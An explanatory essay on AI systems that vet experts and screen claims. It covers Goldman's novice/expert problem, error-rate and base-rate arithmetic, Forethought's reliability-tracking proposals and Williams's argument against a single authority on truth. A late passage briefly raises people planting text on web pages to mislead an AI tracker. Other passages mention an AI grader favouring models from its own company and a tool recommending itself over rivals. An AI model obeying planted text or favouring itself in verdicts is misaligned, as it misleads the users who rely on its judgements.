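# Using AI to vet experts and screen claims, and who checks the systems that do it

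## Why people need help judging experts and claims

Vetting an expert means judging whether a person is competent and honest enough on a topic for others to rely on. Screening a claim means judging whether a statement is true, false or misleading. Licensing boards, editors and professional fact-checkers have long done this work for the public, mostly by hand. Technology companies, governments and volunteers now give part of it to AI systems, particularly language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from text and answer in words. A screener is any system, human or automated, that judges people or claims for others and then labels, ranks or removes them accordingly.

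People want screeners because when two self-described experts contradict each other, a listener who doesn't know the subject well enough can't tell which of them is right. This problem is much older than computers. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or does not trust his opinions enough to judge experts by them. He therefore cannot check an expert's answers against his own, as scientists do with colleagues, and he has to decide before he has time to learn the subject. John Hardwig, another philosopher, had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic, and asked what evidence could justify a novice in preferring one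 expert over another.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

He listed five criteria: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. An AI system can collect material on all five far faster than a person can, but how much that helps depends on whether the novice's problem was a shortage of material. Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that it mostly was not, because applying any of the criteria well takes expertise that the novice lacks.

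Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the novice cannot check it from personal knowledge, and exoteric when the novice can. An expert's case rests mostly on esoteric statements, so the novice can rarely follow the reasoning to its conclusion. But the novice can watch the experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. A language model could assemble both sides' published arguments and list the unanswered objections, which is more than most newspaper readers see. It would have more trouble showing the novice that an answer was good. Levy points out that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly, and industries can hire well-prepared debaters.

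Agreement looks easier, because one can count it. Goldman's warning is that the count may be worthless, and he proves it with a little probability theory. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X(H)* mean that expert X believes it. The weight of X's opinion as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \text{not-}H)}$$

that is, how likely X is to believe the claim if it is true, compared with how likely X is to believe it if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, this ratio gets multiplied by

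$$\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), \text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so X is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. If Y is equally good and works independently, the ratio for both accepting it is 16. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y will accept any claim X accepts, true or false, so the ratio stays at 4, even with a thousand such disciples. Someone who follows X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, also adds nothing. David Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle and holds that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

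An AI system could count papers, citations and signatures at once, and could probably trace many of them to a common source. But it could not tell from the count how much dependence is too much. Scientists rely on each other constantly, as Levy stresses, and the healthy amount of reliance varies by field in ways that insiders understand best. The same caution applies to polling several language models if their makers trained them on overlapping text.

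Checking credentials is the easiest part of vetting experts to automate. Levy describes a ranking proposed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, which runs from an undergraduate degree through a doctorate and active research up to major awards. Anderson thinks anyone can apply it with a simple web search, and a machine can certainly do that search. But the ranking can't settle a dispute when both sides have top credentials. The campaigners who cast doubt on climate science, for example, could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Someone also still has to decide which institutions' credentials count.

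Goldman illustrates the problem of experts' financial interests with published studies of new cancer drugs. Of those with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Matching authors to funders is tedious work that suits a machine, at least where the funders disclose themselves. But the gap has more than one possible explanation (companies may sponsor studies of their more promising drugs), and a list of payments cannot show which one holds in a given case. Bias that runs through a whole discipline is even harder to detect, because the colleagues whom a novice might ask share it.

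Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can't check a forecast of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 today, but anyone there can check it on the day. Someone who keeps getting such forecasts right evidently knows something. The difficulty he saw was mostly getting access to the record, since a juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. An AI system might help a great deal with this, but some questions never get a clear answer. In Levy's example, new brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He also cites the Covid lockdowns, where experts still disagree about the outcome that the forecasts were supposed to predict. He adds that when a record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

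Levy concludes that the criteria only extend trust people already have. People on each side of a dispute trust credentials from the institutions they already trust. An AI system with enough expertise to apply the criteria properly is another supposed expert, and the novice still has to decide whether to believe it.

This seems right for long, organised disputes such as the one over climate, but less damaging for the many everyday cases in which the facts about a person are public and the listener only lacks the time to find them. Goldman ended by asking what "communicational intermediaries" might make reliance on experts less blind. An AI screener might be one, and its record can be tested in the same way as anyone else's.

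### People, claims and consequences

Dallas Amico-Korby, Danks and Harrell (2023), in *Using Verification to Help Social Media Users Recognize Experts*, describe a person with a sore back who searches a video platform and finds "Dr. Bill" promising instant relief. Whether Dr. Bill is a doctor is a question for vetting. Whether his two tips relieve back pain is a question for claim screening, and the answers can come apart. Licensed doctors spread misinformation about Covid, as Amico-Korby and colleagues concede, and a person with no licence can repeat perfectly sound advice. (Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.)

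Vetting a person takes less work than screening each claim, since one judgement covers everything the person goes on to say about the topic. For the same reason, wrongly rejecting a competent person casts doubt on all of those statements. A claim screener has to judge each statement separately, but a mistake about one doesn't carry over to the others.

The effect of a judgement also depends on how the platform acts on it. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, list a platform's options: attach a warning, restrict the post's visibility, or remove it. Warning labels are the mildest option, and the research they review finds that labels from experts reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, even among sceptics. A label also leaves the claim in place, so readers can check whether the screener got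 it wrong. Downranking, which shows a post to fewer people, can happen without the post's author noticing. Removal takes away the post, which outsiders would need to check the decision.

### Too few checkers

Human fact-checkers cannot keep up with what people post, and their numbers are now shrinking. *2026 census* (Erica Ryan, 2026), the Duke Reporters' Lab's yearly count, found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026. Ten had started during 2025 and more than 30 had stopped. Most of the 141 organisations, from 71 countries, that answered a survey about 2025 for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) were small. Of these organisations, 74.5% had budgets under $500,000, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. About 76% called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. Part of the reason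 is that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's average share of the organisations' revenue fell from 45.5% to 34.3%.

People post far more than fact-checkers can check. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in those three months. Even one hundred billion, divided among 437 fact-checking projects, would be about 230 million each. Much of that content makes no factual claim, but the rest would still be far too much to check. Fact-checking is also slow. Augenstein and colleagues note that most people who will ever react to a post have done so before a fact-checker publishes anything.

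*The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) attributes fact-checkers' turn towards AI to funding cuts and the tools' growing efficiency. Just over half of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed had built AI tools into their work, but they do not seem eager to let AI do the judging. The share expecting AI to take the lead within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

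### A worked example

A screener can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a true claim or competent expert that it flags, and a false negative is a false claim or incompetent expert that it lets through. The proportion of its flags that are correct depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of screened claims that are false or of screened experts who are incompetent.

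A hypothetical screener checks 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are false. It catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

- Of the 20,000 false claims it flags 18,000 and misses 2,000.
- Of the 980,000 true claims it flags 49,000 and passes 931,000.

It has raised 67,000 flags, and 18,000 of them are right. That is about 27%, so nearly three flags in four land on a true claim. Yet the screener judged 94.9% of all the claims correctly, and its owner could advertise that figure honestly. (A screener that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

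In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of false claims caught and *f* the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Keeping *s* at 90% and *f* at 5% and changing only the base rate gives this, again for a million claims:

| Base rate | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
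| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 8% | 72,000 | 46,000 | 61% |
| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% |
| 25% | 225,000 | 37,500 | 86% |

Real base rates vary about this much. Science Feedback (2026), a fact-checking organisation that measures misinformation on large platforms in Europe, put the rate at roughly 1% on LinkedIn, 8% on Instagram, 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok. These figures give more weight to posts that more people see, and they come from samples on topics of public interest, so the rate across all posts may well be much lower. YouTube's rate rose from about 8.5% to about 12% between the project's two measurements, which would raise the imaginary screener's figure from 63% to 71% with no change to the screener itself.

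Catching more false claims barely improves the reliability of a screener's flags. If 2% of claims are false, a screener that caught all of them but also flagged 5% of true claims would be right in only 29% of its flags. For 90% of its flags to be right while it catches 90% of false claims, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of true claims. These figures assume that the share of false claims caught (*s*) and the share of true claims wrongly flagged (*f*) stay the same as the mix of claims changes, which may not hold in practice.

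Meta reports better figures than the imaginary screener's. By its own measurement, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. However, those removals cover every kind of rule-breaking, and spam is presumably easier to recognise than a misleading statistic. The percentages also leave out false negatives. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that wrongful actions rise with the total number of actions even when the error rate holds steady, so a small rate can still mean many errors. Meta puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced, which would allow up to 100 million for every 100 billion pieces.

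### Four questions for every screener

Error rates like these can be calculated only if somebody already knows which claims are false. The question to ask before looking at any screener's scores is therefore who chooses the ground truth, meaning the answers taken as correct when measuring accuracy, and who decides how many true claims it is acceptable to flag for each false one caught. Some philosophers object to any central screener because someone has to make these choices, and *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues for many human intermediaries who contest one another's judgements.

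Another question is what evidence the system uses. A system that looks up licences and one that scores old predictions may both rate a person as reliable, but they will fail in different places. Who can contest the decision matters most to the people behind the 49,000 true claims in the example, who need someone with the power to change the result, not just a complaints form. It also matters who can inspect the system. An audit requires access to the system's workings and a stated standard to judge it against, and the law on audits is still patchy.

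## A proposal for automated track records of public figures

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence, if the novice could obtain it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes that language models compile such records for people who speak in public. Forethought is a research organisation that works on how society can safely get through the arrival of advanced AI. It published the text on 25 December 2025 as what is now part of a longer series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which also covers tools for forecasting and negotiation.

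Reliability tracking is the only one of the proposal's five sketches that vets people. Community notes for everything, provenance tracing and rhetoric highlighting deal with claims and arguments, and the remaining sketch is a set of tests for AI systems. Forethought complains that public figures face very few consequences for being wrong. Pundits can keep making forecasts after earlier ones fail, and politicians can count on voters to forget their promises. If anyone could look up their records in a second, both would have a reason to be more careful.

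### From statements to a score

Readers would see a widget in their browser that rates public figures on what they have said before and puts a health warning on the unreliable ones. They could open the individual evaluations and adjust the method. Behind the widget the system would go through roughly these steps, applied here to an invented finance minister:

1. It compiles a database of the minister's past public statements.
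2. It samples specific claims, dates them and sorts them by type. "Unemployment fell last year" is a factual claim, "inflation will be below 3% by December" is a prediction, and "we will open ten hospitals by 2028" is a promise.
3. A language model scores each claim. It compares factual claims with primary sources, predictions with what happened afterwards, and promises with what the minister did and when.
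4. The system combines the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim. It may also look for patterns, for instance that the minister is reliable on employment but overpromises on hospitals.

It makes sense to keep factual claims and promises apart, because they fail for different reasons. A minister who misstates a published figure was careless or dishonest, while one who promised new hospitals and opened none may have lost the budget vote.

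The sampling in step 2 is harder than it looks. If the minister has made 10,000 claims and told one enormous lie, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. The system could favour prominent claims instead, but then someone has to decide which ones are prominent.

Forethought calls all this more or less feasible with today's models. It guesses that checking one claim might take thousands of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), that a useful record needs between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims, and that assessing one person might cost anything from cents to hundreds of dollars. Elsewhere it assumes that 1,000 tokens from a high-quality model cost $0.01 to $0.10. At those prices, 300 claims at 3,000 tokens each would cost $9 to $90, and 10,000 claims would cost $300 to $3,000. An assessment costing only cents would therefore require cheaper models,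 and keeping the largest records within hundreds of dollars would probably require checking only a sample of the claims, which Forethought also suggests. A newspaper could easily afford these sums, but they would be unreasonable for a single viewer curious about a studio guest.

### What a sample of 100 claims can show

Suppose 80 of the minister's 100 sampled claims turn out to be right. If *p* is the share that is right and *n* the number of claims, the usual 95% interval is

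$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.80 \pm 0.078$$

or about 72% to 88%. A rival who scores 70% on another 100 claims may be just as accurate, because the uncertainty in the ten-point difference is about 12 points either way. Ratings by topic are shakier still. With the 100 claims spread evenly over five topics, each topic rating is uncertain by about 18 points in both directions. The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, and a politician who repeats one slogan fifty times has really only given the system one claim to check.

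A larger sample cures this problem, but it doesn't cure bias in the grader. Suppose two politicians from opposite sides are both right 80% of the time, and the language model mislabels 5% of one side's claims and 15% of the other's. The politician from the favoured side gets credit for 95% of the true claims and, by mistake, for 5% of the false ones:

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

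For the other politician the sum is

$$0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.71$$

The table gives the 95% intervals that the system would report for someone who is really right 80% of the time.

| Claims sampled | Perfect grader | Grader wrong on 5% | Grader wrong on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72–88% | 69–85% | 62–80% |
| 400 | 76–84% | 73–81% | 67–75% |
| 10,000 | 79.2–80.8% | 76.2–77.8% | 70.1–71.9% |

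With 100 claims from each politician, nobody could be sure that the two differed in accuracy. Increasing the number to 10,000 would lead the system to report a clear gap between them even though they are equally accurate, and the larger sample would make that false result more convincing.

Forethought expects accuracy problems but thinks builders could very likely make them small enough to leave a meaningful signal. That may be true of the average error, but the errors could still fall more heavily on one side. The grader in this example is right 90% of the time if both sides supply equally many claims, yet it errs on 5% of one side's claims and 15% of the other's. Rechecking 200 of its verdicts on each side would usually reveal that difference and wouldn't be expensive, but both sides would have to accept the people doing the rechecking.

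### Scoring predictions

Asking only whether a prediction came true gives the same mark to someone who thought it 60% likely and someone who was certain. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score instead:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

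The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when the forecaster states the true chance, so overstating or understating it makes the expected score worse. The second term depends only on the question and is largest for questions with the most uncertain outcomes. That gives an advantage to people who avoid such questions.

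Forecasters can get good Brier scores, where lower is better, by choosing easy questions. In a hypothetical example, Ada makes 100 safe predictions, such as that France will still use the euro next month. She gives each a probability of 99%, and 99 come true, so her score is 0.0099. Ben takes 100 questions on which informed people are evenly split, says 70% each time, and is right on 70 of them. His score is 0.21, about 21 times Ada's. But anyone could have matched Ada, while people who said 50% on Ben's questions scored 0.25, so he knew something they didn't. Counting correct predictions also favors Ada, by 99 to 70.

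The remedy is to adjust for how hard the questions were. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier index. Epoch AI explains that an uninformed guess scores 50% on this index and a perfect forecast scores 100%. This adjustment is much easier when many forecasters answer the same questions, but pundits choose their own. They also rarely state a probability. If a pundit says that a recession is "likely" and none comes, the Brier score is 0.36 if the grader reads the word as 60% and 0.81 if the grader reads it as 90%. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes a similar tracker that would either make such statements precise or skip the Brier score and record a rough impression of whether the person was right, with a flag for uncertainty. The rough impression is probably fairer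 to the speaker, but outsiders would find it much harder to check.

### Vague claims, disputed facts, gaming and lawsuits

For vague claims, Forethought's "best guess" is to take a weighted average over the plausible interpretations. Suppose someone said that AI would transform medicine within five years, and the grader gives 40% weight to a modest reading that came true and 60% to an ambitious one that did not. The claim then scores 0.4. This seems reasonable for a single claim, but it pulls vague speakers towards the middle of the scale. A pundit whose exact predictions come true only 30% of the time would score better by making vague claims like this one. The same LessWrong post complains that speakers already benefit from being vague, and averaging would not entirely stop that.

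For disputed facts, Forethought suggests letting users specify which sources they trust, marking claims as controversial, or both. Levy's objection that people on each side already trust different institutions applies to user-chosen sources. Two voters could look up the same minister and see opposite ratings, each computed correctly. Leaving controversial claims unscored would avoid this, but novices would get no help with the disputes where they most need it. Still, both sides may well accept the statistics office as a source for the minister's unemployment figure, and a lot of political talk consists of claims like that.

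Forethought also worries that scores would encourage people to be boring or to delete statements that now look wrong, so it would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes things. Archived copies make deletions fairly easy to catch, but "interesting" is much harder to define. A bonus for it could bring back the bold, unfounded claims that the tracker was supposed to discourage. A bonus based on how far a prediction departs from what most forecasters expect, given only if the prediction comes true, would be closer to what Forethought seems to want.

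To deal with the risk of lawsuits, Forethought advises publishing the method in full and making clear that the tool only reports what the method produces. It says this "probably helps" but gives no legal argument. A health warning next to someone's name is a damaging statement about them, and the politician marked down from 80% to 71% would have a real grievance, whatever a court decided. Publishing the method and the individual verdicts would at least let that politician find the mistakes.

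### Three tools that work on claims

Community notes for everything would extend a system already used on the social network X, where users write short corrections and X shows those that people across the political spectrum find helpful. Forethought imagines similar notes beside doubtful claims anywhere on the internet. AI systems would write the notes, and a classifier would predict whether a large consensus of that page's readers would find a note helpful. Notes could then appear before anyone had rated them, and actual ratings would later serve as the ground truth. The classifier would therefore learn to predict what readers approve of, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing.

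Forethought estimates the cost at $0.01 to $0.10 for a tweet-length post, which is negligible for a post with thousands of readers. But one hundred billion posts, fewer than Facebook and Instagram receive every three months, would cost at least a billion dollars, so the system would have to pick the posts that many people see.

Provenance tracing would show where a claim came from. The software would split documents into single claims, trace each one back through its citations, and infer unstated links. It would then score the reliability of every source in the chain, lowering the score for conflicts of interest and for groups of papers that merely cite each other. This tool is the most relevant to Goldman's warning about disciples, because it could show that a thousand agreeing articles all rest on one press release. Forethought concedes that errors might accumulate when a language model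 works on its own earlier output. If the model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a chain of five links right 77% of the time and a chain of ten right 60% of the time.

Rhetoric highlighting would mark sentences that are persuasive but misleading, for example because they quote selectively, use loaded language or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. It would compare the text with the works it cites, run classifiers for different kinds of fault, and show only the flags that seem most useful. A person who reads 30 pages in an hour, at 20 sentences per page, reads 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens per call, checking them takes three million tokens, which Forethought prices at between $1 and hundreds of dollars. Writers might benefit more than readers, since an author pays once to check a text that thousands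 of people will read.

### What people have built so far

Forethought mentions that early prototypes of reliability tracking exist. The largest attempt published since then covers one person, Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies. For *Marcus AI Claims Dataset*, a programmer who posts as davegoldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Two separate pipelines, one using Claude and the other ChatGPT, scored the claims against the evidence as of March 2026. After reconciling the two sets of verdicts, davegoldblatt found that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and that his specific technical criticisms held up best.

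With that many claims, the sampling error is only about two percentage points if the claims are independent, which is doubtful because Marcus often returns to the same themes. The choice of graders is a bigger worry. Marcus writes about the failings of language models and the companies that build them, and the graders were models from two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their agreement is also weaker evidence if their training text overlapped. The result mostly favoured Marcus, which makes bias against him less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

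A broader project, now in preparation, aims to publish reports on individual thinkers and a dashboard that ranks many of them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* reports promising early results from automating parts of an older study, in which the research group Arb scored three futurists' predictions by hand. One commenter wanted to look up the exact wording of every prediction, or at least of a large random sample. Another said he would not cite the tool to a policymaker if its makers had cherry-picked the people in it, and admitted being tempted to nominate Marcus because he expected him to do badly. The reply was that the dashboard should cover a good range of people, but that it made sense to pick particular thinkers for the first reports because readers would find those most useful. Picking them is fair for reports on individuals,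 as long as nobody uses the reports to compare camps.

The LessWrong post proposed a site that would combine forecasts from prediction platforms with predictions made in interviews and podcasts, including predictions by people who hadn't agreed to take part. Its author tried to build the site with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but found it too difficult to do in one sitting.

### Getting people to use it

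Most of the value in Forethought's plan depends on wide use. Its closing argument contrasts two stable conditions for a society. In one, people mostly tell the truth in public and others investigate anyone who seems dishonest, so honesty is usually the best policy. In the other, lying is so common that nobody bothers to punish it, so people benefit from lying. Forethought hopes that making claims easier to check could move societies towards the honest condition, and it expects this change in incentives to do more good than the help to individual readers.

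The argument works only if a bad rating hurts the speaker. A politician whose supporters have never seen the widget, or think it is rigged, is not hurt by a score of 40%. Forethought recognizes part of this problem. It expects unreliable figures to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival tools, and it thinks an auditable method is probably essential.

Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) presented the sketches in *Some tools for collective epistemics* on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for problems they might have missed. They did not answer the objections in the thread, so readers must look for answers in the original text.

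A commenter called mako yass objected that hardly anyone installs browser extensions. Even ad blockers, which nearly everyone would like, have reached only about 30% of internet users after decades. Forethought had already accepted that most people won't seek out such tools. It suggests building them into platforms that people already use or supplying them to experts, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. Building the tools into platforms answers the objection about reach, but it also gives the platforms control, since a social network that displays reliability ratings can decide whose ratings to display.

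The same commenter thought that notes across the whole web would need moderation, and that Reddit-style voting requires more people than most pages attract. Forethought's classifier would partly solve the voting problem, because it can approve a note without waiting for a crowd. But it has to learn from real ratings, and pages with few readers supply the fewest. Henry Stanley, who was building a browser extension for such notes, proposed starting with the top 20 posts on Hacker News, which seems a better way to begin because those posts would have enough readers to rate the notes.

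Another suggestion in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' thread was to put the tools inside AI assistants rather than browsers. mako yass replied that a system controlled by a language model can't yet withstand the constant hostile input on the open web. Forethought's text doesn't really address this problem. Its remedies for gaming deal with people who change what they say, but a reliability tracker also has to read pages written by the people it rates, who could plant text there to mislead it.

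Lack of interest may be harder to overcome than any of this. One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that the main difficulty is getting people to want accuracy, because much of what they say about distant events serves to show loyalty to their group. If so, the best first customers are those who lose money or time by being wrong. Forethought's suggested starting points include selling investors assessments of companies' statements and helping managers learn whose predictions inside an organisation deserve attention.

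### If people trust the wrong tracker

*Design Sketches* admitted that the same technology could make matters much worse and promised a later article on the risks. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* appears to be that article. It warns that people may stay with an early, mediocre tool because they are used to trusting it, that they may lose the habit of thinking critically, and that powerful actors could use AI to discredit or sabotage honest tools. It also expects speakers to adapt. In one scenario, politicians respond to rhetoric highlighting with subtler language, although Forethought thinks the overall effect would still be strongly positive, partly because provenance is hard to fake.

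Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names "trust lock-in" as the central concern for tools that track misinformation, meaning that many people come to trust a tool that doesn't deserve it, the tool recommends itself over its rivals, and better ones can't displace it. Building a good tracker used to take editorial judgement and expert knowledge, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI takes over the development work, the main requirement becomes computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

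The LessWrong post describes a related danger, which is that someone could reach the top of the rankings with an excellent record and then use the resulting trust to mislead everyone when it matters most. The author thinks the risk is manageable if people don't rely on a handful of highly rated forecasters. But a ranking encourages people to do that, and the post includes a warning from Thomas Larsen that people may start basing their views on each other's reputations instead of examining the question.

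A commenter under *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly*, the LessWrong copy of the article on risks, doubted that the graders are good enough. He said he could not trust an AI system's verdict on the conclusions of a paper from a field he didn't know, and he saw little improvement outside areas such as mathematics and programming, where a system can quickly find out whether it was right. Another commenter expected general reasoning to improve as models get better at monitoring their own thinking. Forethought concedes much of the objection. It says tools can become fairly useful by relying on the models' generally sensible judgement, but are hard to make excellent where nobody can measure quality. This is less of a problem for reliability tracking than for most of the other sketches, because many predictions and promises can be checked later whether or not the grader understands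 the field. It is most serious for factual claims in contested subjects.

To address misplaced trust, Forethought proposes letting outsiders inspect how the tools work and measure how they behave, so that an open record can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It also wants good tools in use early. It argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway and that it would be a pity if the people most worried about lock-in held back, but the builder of a bad tracker could use the same argument to justify moving quickly.

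## The argument against a single authority on truth

Forethought recommends responding to a bad tracker with a better one that outsiders can inspect. Richard Williams doubts that any inspection could justify making a single system the final authority on truth. In *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, he considers AI systems that enforce rules against misinformation by fact-checking posts, showing them to fewer people or deleting them. He argues that the builders of such a system can't easily know whether it works.

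### The circle

To know that a flagged post is misinformation, the builders have to know that the process that flagged it is reliable. To know that the process is reliable, they have to know that the posts it flags are misinformation. Each piece of knowledge depends on the other, so builders who start with neither can't get either. (Philosophers call the general form of this puzzle the problem of the criterion.)

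Williams uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as his example. By his account, the European Medicines Agency's figures come to about one reported death for every 100,000 doses of Covid vaccine, so people have died after vaccination. But that doesn't mean the vaccine killed them, and calling it a killer holds it to a standard of safety that people rarely apply to anything else. Williams counts the phrase as misinformation because true statements can also mislead. A screener can look up the number of deaths, but deciding whether the phrase misleads takes judgement, and anyone testing the screener would have to make that judgement first.

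He thinks AI systems mostly judge claims by generic features of misinformation, and so pass falsehoods that lack those features and flag sound statements that have them. The argument that a fast screener does enough good across millions of posts to outweigh its mistakes relies on knowing its error rates, which the circularity puts in doubt.

### Expert consensus, free speech and education

Williams objects to testing the screener against expert consensus, because the builders would first have to choose which agreements to count, and this is not much easier than finding the truth. A consensus may look unanimous only because someone left out the dissenters. Dissenters may also go along with a statement because they had a fair hearing and the government needs advice, in which case the agreement is a practical compromise. A majority only shows how many experts agree, which can be weak evidence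 that they are right, as in Goldman's example of the thousand disciples.

The philosopher Peter Vickers has listed 30 scientific facts that he expects to last, including that the Sun is a star and that DNA has a double helix. Experts tend to settle the easy questions first, so a screener could get all 30 right and still do very badly on the disputes people want it for. In Williams's view, a narrow test can therefore make a bad screener look reliable. A broader standard, such as whether other teams have replicated a finding, can reject good research whose methods suit a local purpose or a small budget. Williams thinks such a standard can therefore make a good screener look unreliable.

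This shows that consensus is an imperfect measure, but it can still be useful. If the experts are right about 95% of claims, a screener that repeats them will score 100% on the test and be right 95% of the time. Many users would accept that. But the test can't reveal the other 5%, which are the claims on which the public most needs someone to disagree with the experts.

Williams then considers relying on free speech instead, which John Stuart Mill defended in the nineteenth century as a way of finding the truth. Mill argued that when an unpopular minority is right, it can persuade the majority to give up an error. When the minority is wrong, answering it gives the majority better reasons for what it already believed. A screener that deletes minority opinions deprives the public of both benefits.

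But debate can also fail in both cases, because a mistaken minority may be persuasive and a mistaken majority may answer its critics with cleverer excuses. Williams cites another philosopher, Daniel Williams, who argues that people gain attention and status by supplying appealing justifications for false beliefs. In either case, the public thinks debate has worked, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell that it hasn't.

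Teaching people to recognise misinformation runs into a similar difficulty. Paul Thagard's book *Falsehoods Fly* (2024) describes how good and bad information differ in how people acquire it, reason from it, remember it and pass it on. Richard Williams accepts that such lessons may help inattentive people with obvious cases. But teachers can't measure how well a course works on disputed claims unless they already know which of those claims are false. He also thinks it is unfair to leave all the work to citizens.

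### Competing intermediaries

Williams's own proposal relies on knowledge intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who carry information from researchers to the public. Like Goldman's novice, most citizens can't judge a finding by its data and methods, but Williams thinks intermediaries who know a particular audience can give that audience other reasons to trust the finding. People whom public institutions have treated badly may reasonably want more reassurance about a new vaccine than people who expect those institutions to look after them. An intermediary they trust can put their worries to the experts, while rival intermediaries criticize its mistakes. An AI system may serve as another intermediary, open to the same criticism.

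Williams acknowledges the weak point, which he calls the symmetry problem. Bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win an audience's trust. Expert consensus might tell the two apart, but someone has to choose the consensus. He concludes that there is typically no neutral way to separate them, and that pretending otherwise would be worse.

### Claims that events can settle

A builder can test a screener on claims that can be checked without it, as was possible for Forethought's track records. For example, the builder can compare the screener's verdicts on predictions with what happened later, and its verdicts on how a senator voted with the public record. These tests aren't circular, because the evidence that a claim is false doesn't come from the screener.

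Williams objects that builders can test only a very small sample of a screener's decisions, but a small sample is less of a problem than he suggests if it is random. The imaginary screener described earlier raised 67,000 flags, of which 27% were right. Rechecking a random 400 of them would be enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points, and 400 would also be enough for 67 million flags.

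His objection is much stronger when the sample isn't random, as is the case with claims that events settle. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 claims eventually get a clear answer, and the screener was right on 95% of those. Its overall accuracy is 95% if it does equally well on the other 700, but 70.5% if it is right on only 60% of them. We can't tell from the 300 settled claims which of these is true.

Many of the claims that people fight about are unsettled. No later event can decide whether the phrase "killer vaccine" is misleading, for example, and the lockdown forecasts that Levy mentions are also unsettled. Even when a claim can be settled, in an emergency the answer may come long after the platform had to decide, and by then the company may have replaced the model it tested. Rerunning the test on the new model doesn't help if its training text already contains the answer.

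Even the standard test sets are less reliable than they seem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) sorted a sample of automated checkers' apparent errors on four datasets into model errors, annotators' mistakes and debatable cases. In all four datasets, the distinction between a refuted claim and one with too little evidence was ambiguous.

Using a second AI system as the grader doesn't solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the ground truth for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models.

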